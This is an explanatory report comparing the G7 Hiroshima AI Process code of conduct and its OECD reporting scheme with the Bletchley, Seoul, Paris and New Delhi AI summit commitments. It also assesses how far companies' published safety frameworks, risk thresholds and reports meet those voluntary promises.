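# The Hiroshima AI Process compared with the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summit commitments

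## The agreements and what each asks for

The Hiroshima AI Process is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by the G7, an informal group of seven large industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union (EU) also takes part. The process consists of guiding principles, a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers, and a scheme under which organisations report publicly on how they follow the code. The reports go to the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries that gathers data and drafts common policy standards. The G7 built the Hiroshima texts on the AI principles that the OECD adopted in 2019.

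Over the same years, governments have held international AI summits at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each produced a declaration or set of promises. All of these agreements are soft law, meaning that states or companies accept them but they carry no legal force or penalties. A government that breaks one may lose credibility with the other signatories, but no court or treaty body is responsible for enforcing it.

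Several of the agreements concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) officially defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Read literally, this definition includes every leading model since November 2023, when the declaration was issued, but in ordinary use the threshold rises as models improve.

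### The sequence

- May 2023: G7 leaders start the Hiroshima AI Process, as the South China Morning Post reported.
- 30 October 2023: in a joint statement, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcome the guiding principles and the code of conduct.
- 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit.
- 1 December 2023: G7 digital ministers endorse a wider policy framework that includes the code, a step that Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, treat as the first policy package of its kind from the group.
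- May 2024: 16 companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 10–11 February 2025: the AI Action Summit in Paris ends with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.
- February 2026: the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi produces a declaration by governments and two commitments by companies.

### The Hiroshima code and principles

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code) is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models (large models that can serve as the base for many uses). These organisations may be companies, universities, civil society groups or public bodies. The G7 set no threshold of size or computing power for "most advanced", so developers have to judge whether the code applies to them. The code is "voluntary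 guidance", and the G7 meant it partly for use while governments work out more lasting or more detailed rules.

In plain words, the 11 actions are:

1. Look for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life, before and after release, using both in-house and independent outside testing.
2. After release, watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and deal with them.
3. Publish a report on every significant new release, covering what the system can and cannot do, the safety evaluations, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).
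4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics.
5. Write, carry out and disclose policies on governance, privacy and risk management.
6. Protect models, algorithms, servers and data against theft and leaks, including by insiders.
7. Where it is technically feasible, use watermarks or similar methods so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
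8. Give priority to research on safety, security and social risks, and to tools that reduce them.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

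The code's wording is much firmer in some places than in others. Under action 1, organisations "commit" to pay attention to a list of risks, and under action 8 they "commit" to do safety research. Most of the other actions use "should". On technical standards, data quality and copyright, the G7 only "encouraged" developers to act. Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear throughout, which leaves developers considerable room to decide what following the code means.

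The risk list under action 1 is the part of the code closest to the concerns of the early summits. It includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also covers bias, privacy violations, disinformation and the chance that a single event sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community. The G7 attached no measurement to any of these risks, so if a developer's tests find bioweapons risk, the code does not specify the level at which the developer should stop.

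The G7 comes closest to a stopping rule in a general passage before the 11 actions. It describes as "not acceptable" ways of developing or deploying advanced AI that erode democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, help terrorists, promote criminal misuse, or create substantial dangers for safety, security or human rights. The passage is broad, but it contains no examples and no test of what counts as "substantial", and the G7 assigned nobody to decide whether a given system falls under it.

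The guiding principles have nearly the same 11 headings as the code, so the two documents are easy to confuse. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has less text under each heading and doesn't list specific risks to test for. It is also meant for a wider audience. The principles "should apply to all AI actors", where relevant, and their opening lines mention organisations that use advanced systems as well as those that build them. A follow-up document, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, states this wider scope explicitly and acknowledges that different actors have different responsibilities.

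The code is more detailed than the principles but not stricter on every point. The principles plainly support appropriate transparency about training datasets, while the code lists transparency as one of several data measures that developers "could" take. The principles also rule out systems that "enable" criminal misuse, while the code rules out those that "promote" it, which seems narrower. Only the code explicitly mentions copyright-protected content.

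In the code, the G7 promised only to develop proposals for tools to monitor compliance, in consultation with the OECD and others. The OECD reporting scheme came later.

### Bletchley: governments recognise a problem

The Bletchley Declaration, issued two days after the G7 leaders' statement, sets out governments' own plans, and no company is a party to it. The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia as well as all seven G7 members. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

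In much of the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories acknowledge that frontier models carry particular risks, both from deliberate misuse and from failures to keep a system under control and in line with human intent. They single out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They say the risks are hard to predict partly because nobody fully understands the models' capabilities.

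The promises are more modest. The signatories resolve to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies in their own countries, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and meet again in 2024. Each country's approach may differ according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The signatories state the principle that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. They also note that common principles and codes of conduct may be useful, but don't mention Hiroshima, though the G7 had published such texts that week.

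At Seoul, 16 companies (later 20) each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will measure and limit severe risks from its models. They also promised to set risk thresholds, the levels at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. The deadline for both was the Paris summit.

### Paris: a wider agenda and two absences

By that deadline, the governments' agenda had changed. The Paris summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and better-coordinated international governance. Nine founding countries also launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on work.

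The Paris statement covers safety in a short paragraph near the end. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, without asking companies to account for them. They say they will keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency. The statement does not use the word "frontier". It includes the Hiroshima process in a list of existing initiatives that the signatories acknowledge.

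The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories as of 11 February 2025. A footnote in this French version limits the statement to civilian uses of AI. China, India and five of the G7's seven members signed. The other two, the United States and the United Kingdom, did not sign, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* confirms.

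A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

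The United States declined to explain its refusal, the Law Gazette reported. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That concern may explain the refusal, but the US government did not give it as a reason.

### New Delhi: more signatures, lighter promises

A year later, both the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The version on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) also lists China, Russia and Iran as endorsers. The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks that figure down into 86 countries and two international organisations. More joined afterwards, and the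 ministry's undated list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

So many could agree because the text asks for little. It is short, yet it uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and it never uses "safety" or "risk". Under seven headings, from energy efficiency to skills, the participants mostly "take note of" or "recognize" optional projects, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* links the American endorsement to this soft wording. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, repeated that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, so its signature shows at most that it is open to cooperation that leaves it free to do as it likes.

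AI companies made two promises in New Delhi. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the first is to analyse real-world use of their systems and publish the findings in anonymised, aggregated form. The second is to improve how they test those systems across languages and cultures. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* (2026) describes the language commitment as welcome and the first of its kind, but nonbinding.

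The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names 11 participating firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Indian developers Sarvam AI and BharatGen. It says the usage findings are due by the next summit, which Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) places in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group also expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting scheme, which would give the G7's process a role in following up a summit promise.

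### The terms side by side

In the table's last column, "none stated" means that the agreement itself sets no penalty. Conduct that breaches the agreement may still break a law, and any penalty would then come from that law.

| Agreement | Who promises | To do what | By when | What must be published | Who checks | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Organisations that choose to follow it; the G7 wrote it | Carry out 11 actions on testing, security, openness, research and data | No deadline | Reports on significant new releases; governance and risk policies | Nobody under the code itself; the OECD later began collecting public reports | None stated |
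| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand since October 2024 | Study frontier risks together, build national policies, support research | Meet again in 2024; otherwise no deadline | Nothing required; developers encouraged to be open about their plans | Nobody | None stated |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Set risk thresholds; not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below them | The Paris summit, February 2025 | A safety framework, and how outsiders take part in assessment, if at all | No outside body named | None stated |
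| Paris statement (February 2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Pursue six priorities, including access, sustainability and jobs | No deadline | Nothing required | Nobody | None stated |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026 | Cooperate on seven themes through voluntary projects | No deadline | Nothing required | Nobody | None stated |
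| New Delhi company commitments (February 2026) | At least 11 AI developers | Study real-world use; improve testing across languages and cultures | Usage findings by the Geneva summit, 2027 | Anonymised, aggregated usage findings | No outside body named; companies may report through the Hiroshima scheme | None stated |

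## How companies report under the Hiroshima code, and what reviewers found

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 governments promised to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Hiroshima code. The OECD then drew up a questionnaire for organisations to answer publicly, with advice from a task force of 17 organisations that included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* dates the questionnaire's launch to 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. None of the summit agreements includes a common questionnaire of this kind.

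### Filing a report

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) has broad rules on who may file a report. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI is eligible if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body now run with the OECD), or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. These rules still exclude organisations from some countries that support the process.

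The OECD's definition of "advanced" is broad too. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which describes nearly any modern AI product. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea was among the first to file a report.

The first version of the questionnaire has 39 questions under seven themes, which together cover the code's 11 actions:

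1. finding and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and keeping information secure;
3. publishing documentation on what advanced systems can and cannot do;
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents;
5. ways for people to recognise AI-generated content;
6. research on safety and social risks;
7. benefits for people and the world.

Most of the questions are open, with no limit on the length of answers. The first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* concerns how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* reports that Naohiro Furukawa, who handles AI governance at the Japanese firm ABEJA, told a Tokyo audience he had found it hard to work out what the OECD meant by that phrase.

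The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under that organisation's name, but does not certify them. In a disclaimer above its list of reports, the OECD warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Under the more exact rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

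Under the pilot rules, an organisation must also file again at least every 12 months, though the OECD (2026) only "invited" yearly updates in its later press release. If an organisation lapses, the OECD removes it from a page that displays participants' names and logos. The OECD may also remove an organisation for ignoring a request for more information or for acting inconsistently with its own report. This last ground could matter a good deal, since it turns a description of company practice into something like a promise. But OECD staff don't check the substance of reports, so someone outside would probably have to find the discrepancy and tell them about it.

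### The first round

Published counts of the first reports differ because their authors counted on different dates. The OECD's list makes it possible to reconcile them:

- End of April 2025: 19 reports.
- June 2025: 20, after TELUS Digital of Canada filed.
- Late November 2025: 24, after Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA.
- 29 December 2025: 25, after the Indian firm Infosys.

The OECD itself published the first analysis, in September 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) examined the 20 reports then available. The OECD has since described the study as covering 25 reports, but five of those arrived after it was published. Announcing the results, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods such as adversarial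 testing.

The OECD runs the scheme and wants more companies to join it, so it is not a disinterested reviewer. More importantly, it relied on the companies' own answers, which it had not verified. Its analysis is a useful summary of reported practice, but it can't establish that the practices work. It also can't measure improvement, because this was the first round of reports.

Bogen and colleagues offer a more independent assessment in a January 2026 study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American non-profit organisations. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the scheme or who worked for civil society groups, developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems).

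The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of specific models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. A customer comparing how two suppliers test their models could therefore find details of a particular model in one report and a company policy in the other.

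Even where the reports covered the same topics, they contained little that a reader could check. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark results or other metrics. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Companies tended to confirm that they had policies on privacy without explaining, for example, how they obscured personal details in training data. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?"

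Some of the biggest developers were less specific than smaller firms, although they had the most to report and the staff to report it. Some wrote at length about governance but were vague about how their policies worked. Others gave short, uniform answers and linked to documents on their own websites. About a third of all the reports relied heavily on links. Linking saves the company work, but if it later edits or deletes a linked page, readers can no longer tell from the report what the company disclosed that year.

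The survey is the weakest part of the study. About half of the respondents knew of the scheme but not its details. Bogen and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, a convenience sample that cannot represent the AI community as a whole. It probably overstates awareness, since people on specialist lists are more likely than most to have heard of a G7 reporting scheme. The study's analysis of the reports doesn't have this problem, because the reports are public and anyone can repeat the analysis.

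The study also discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and that one author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. Its criticism of the large developers' reports is more credible given these ties, but its verdict that the scheme is a "significant advancement" in international governance needs more caution.

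### Why companies took part, and why they resist ranking

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file: seven Japanese companies, plus Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most interviewees had written their company's answers, and they spoke in a personal capacity for 30 to 45 minutes. The other eight, including Anthropic, did not take part.

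The companies wrote their reports for different readers. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD, or influence over regulators at home. Others wanted to reassure business customers or win the public's trust. Many interviewees also found the process useful internally, because departments had to compare what they were doing to answer the questions. At the Tokyo College event in November 2025, Miho Naganuma of NEC said the company took part because it expected the scheme to align with future Japanese policy and wanted industry's views included from the design stage.

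This variety explains some of the unevenness that Bogen and colleagues found. A report meant for a client's engineers will contain different information from one meant for shareholders. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report. This would help readers interpret the report, but not compare it with one written for a different audience.

In June 2025 the researchers showed a sample ranking of the reports, with criteria, to a meeting of interviewees, Japanese officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues take the objection seriously, arguing that crude scores would discourage companies from filing, and that companies that did file would try to raise their scores instead of being more open. They would rather leave audits to separate schemes and give companies credit for reporting.

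The argument is a good reason not to rank companies in a crude league table, but a weaker reason not to compare their reports at all. It also comes partly from companies that would have been ranked. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist closer comparison because it could expose gaps in their practices. The OECD set up the scheme partly to make risk measures comparable, so a reader who compares two reports is using them as intended.

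### Version 2.0

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. It kept the seven themes but changed some of the questions, according to a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD (2026) says model developers, application developers and deployers can now concentrate on the questions relevant to their role. Several questions combine tick-boxes with room for explanation. The new version also includes questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some autonomy. Organisations can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue instead of describing them.

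The OECD meant the simpler form mainly to attract small firms. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes about three to four hours to complete. That seems optimistic for a large company whose departments have to agree on the answers, which several Japanese interviewees had described as a significant challenge.

More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to file under the new version (57, according to the Japanese ministry). By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 of the new reports, 31 on 2 October and four in November. Microsoft and OpenAI had filed as pledged. Anthropic, which had reported in 2025, also filed, though it was not on the list of pledges. An American entry published on the same day appears to be Google's.

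Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged were on the list by then. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those missing. They had not strictly broken the pledge, because it had no deadline. Meta, which helped shape the original questionnaire, is not on the list for either year.

The OECD encouraged organisations to file by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analytical review, which has not yet been published. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post of 23 November 2026, says the review will draw on submissions received by 15 January 2027. For now, only that post and a second one are available, both based on the 31 reports from June to September.

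The second post, OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, illustrates what the new format makes possible. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, and not just the underlying model. A regulator or a customer could use these figures, for example, to ask the other 18 why they don't report doing this. The figures are still counts of what organisations report about themselves.

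### Does comparison cost participation?

The main defence of the loose first version is that it let very different organisations take part. Some interviewees told Ema and colleagues that the vague definition of advanced AI had made it possible to include small language models, openly released models and agents. OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* makes the same case, but acknowledges that the looseness made reports harder to compare.

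The first round only partly supports this defence. The 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied came from eight countries and included telecoms operators, consultancies and start-ups as well as makers of large models. But 18 had at least 250 employees, and only three had fewer than ten. Some people told the researchers that open questions could put companies off, because companies have to decide what to include and how to present it. Small firms often lack the staff and policy knowledge to do that.

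There is no sign that the more structured form in version 2.0 reduced participation overall. In about six months, 35 organisations filed, compared with 25 in all of 2025, and 19 of the 35 were new. Nine of the organisations that filed in 2025 had not filed again under their own names by the end of November. These figures are only a rough test of whether the earlier form's open questions had attracted organisations. The OECD had collected pledges in advance, and the number of French organisations rose from none to ten in the year of France's G7 presidency, which suggests that political encouragement explains much of the increase.

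The defence also conflates two kinds of flexibility. A consultancy that trains no models needs to be able to skip questions about training data, and role-specific questions allow for that. That doesn't justify letting two model developers answer the same question about testing differently, one with a policy and the other with a set of results. The OECD can keep the freedom to skip questions while asking organisations in the same position for more uniform answers.

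Version 2.0 therefore deals with the first round's confusion about roles, its burden on small firms and, in part, the difficulty of comparing free text. The changes the OECD announced do not include required metrics or independent checks, so a company can tick a box for red-teaming without disclosing how often the attacks succeeded.

### Risks and the measures against them

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, find that even with its new questions, the OECD does not ask organisations which AI risks they face or which measure deals with which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole process for managing risk without naming a single risk. They welcome the structured format and the questions on agents and systemic risks. In one question, the OECD also invites organisations to describe contexts in which their systems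 could pose intolerable risk, an idea close to the Seoul risk thresholds.

Outsiders can't judge whether a safety measure is adequate unless the company states which risk it is meant to address. For example, having people review a model's outputs might help against biased hiring recommendations but do almost nothing to prevent theft of the model.

The paper's main research gives some reason to think that companies won't supply the link unless asked. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 large listed companies, including any Hiroshima reports they found, for acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none. Seventy-one reported some measures against AI risk, but they rarely tied a measure to a specific risk. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly traded, so it is better evidence about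 big business in general than about the leading AI developers. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, and some of MIT FutureTech's other funders are in the sample. According to the paper, none of them influenced the results.

As a remedy, Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a short common list of risks, with additions for their sector and their role in AI. For example, every large company would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks. A large bank would also report on fraud and, if it deploys AI, on the risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

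Saeri and colleagues take hope from climate reporting, which began with companies voluntarily disclosing emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats. Researchers collected and measured these disclosures. In 2017 an international task force issued common recommendations, which later became part of mandatory standards. Saeri and colleagues place AI reporting at the start of the same path, with the Hiroshima scheme as a first attempt at a common format.

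The precedent shows that voluntary disclosure can prepare the way for a mandate, but not that it is enough by itself. The paper's best evidence of changed behaviour is from the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the government made reporting compulsory. Climate reporting is also easier to quantify, because companies can count emissions in tonnes, while the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon has no comparable unit. The first Hiroshima reports contained few metrics of any kind that a regulator might start from.

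## Risk thresholds under the Seoul commitments, and how far companies met them

A company that signs the Seoul commitments has to name the level of risk at which it would stop. The text of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) amounts to a procedure with five steps:

1. Assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
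2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close each model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
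5. Publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit.

Companies can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or where people will use it, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". They may withhold details from the public that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

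Many of the other Seoul commitments overlap with the Hiroshima code, including red-teaming, cybersecurity, labels for AI-generated content and research on social risks. Unlike the Hiroshima code, though, the Seoul commitments require each company to state the level of risk at which it would stop developing or deploying a model, so outsiders can hold the company to what it stated.

Letting each company set its own threshold is an obvious weakness. A company that tolerates a lot of risk can meet every commitment while releasing a model that a more cautious company would hold back. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The Paris statement nine months later did not include any shared thresholds.

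### How one company's thresholds work

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then promises safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

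*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes extracts from OpenAI's policy and others. In biology, OpenAI would rate a model High if it gave people with basic technical training "meaningful" help to create a known threat, and Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

These thresholds describe a model's capabilities, not the probability of harm. Capabilities are easier to test because a company can compare how much progress novices make with and without the model, while the chance of an actual attack depends on many factors that no laboratory can measure. But two honest evaluators could still disagree about whether the model's help was "meaningful".

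OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, in this case for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by preparing stronger safeguards for the release. The Seoul text allows this, because it treats a risk that reaches the threshold as intolerable only if the company can't reduce it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. A group of its own leaders makes a recommendation, which top management can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

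### Who published a framework

Ten months after the Paris deadline, eight of the 20 signatories still hadn't clearly kept the simplest promise, to publish a framework for severe risks. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

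The deadline probably prompted some companies to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released first versions of their frameworks by the month of the Seoul summit. But Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, a saved copy of METR's list, dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February, two days before the Paris summit opened. OpenAI (2025) published a report on its own progress for the summit, which mentions strict access controls, penetration testing and rewards for people who find security flaws.

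Some of the frameworks also lacked elements that the commitments call for. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three elements, and Cohere's had none. At the end of 2025, therefore, fewer than a third of the signatories had a published policy with all three.

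Two of the six companies without a framework, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none on 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some companies that already had frameworks revised or added to them. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 by November. In May OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU law. It says OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The Seoul text permits revisions as long as companies publish their reasons.

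### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". In the study's 2026 revision, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

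The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is probably the most useful figure in the study, because some company has already made each of the promises behind it, so the others can't easily dismiss the score as impossible. It is less clear whether one company could adopt all of those promises at once.

All 12 companies' frameworks score below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate, the feature that most distinguishes the Seoul commitments from the Hiroshima process. Many of their thresholds rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions, and no company publishes the probability or severity of the harms it has identified. Seven of the 12 also score zero on involving internal auditors.

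Low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They took it from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of their co-authors. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

More fundamentally, the study scores written promises, not conduct, so a company that ignores its detailed policy will outscore one with careful engineers and a vague policy. A company can also earn credit for a threshold that is far too high. xAI is an example of the gap between promise and conduct. It committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the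 ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, released in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

Research on an earlier set of commitments came closer to measuring what companies did. Starting in July 2023, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming, security and watermarking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

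A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and some of the 16 hardly develop models. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders had little besides public evidence to judge companies by. The Seoul commitments improved on this by making publication part of the promise, though they named nobody to check whether companies kept it.

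OpenAI's scores of 83% in this study and 33% in SaferAI's are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for public evidence that the company had done something it promised in 2023, while Stelling and colleagues compared its policy with a much stricter standard for what a company should promise.

### Weaker pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers both policies and conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

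Most importantly for the Seoul commitments, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute traces Anthropic's change to version 3.0 of the company's policy and recommends reversing it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stop at the same time on verifiable terms. A reasonable argument for this condition is that a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But if every company waits for the others, none of them stops. According to the index, neither company has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model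 has no exception for what competitors do, so a policy with that exception is hard to reconcile with it.

The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. This affects the grades, which depend partly on whether a company endorses a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company can lose credit on either indicator without having built a more dangerous model.

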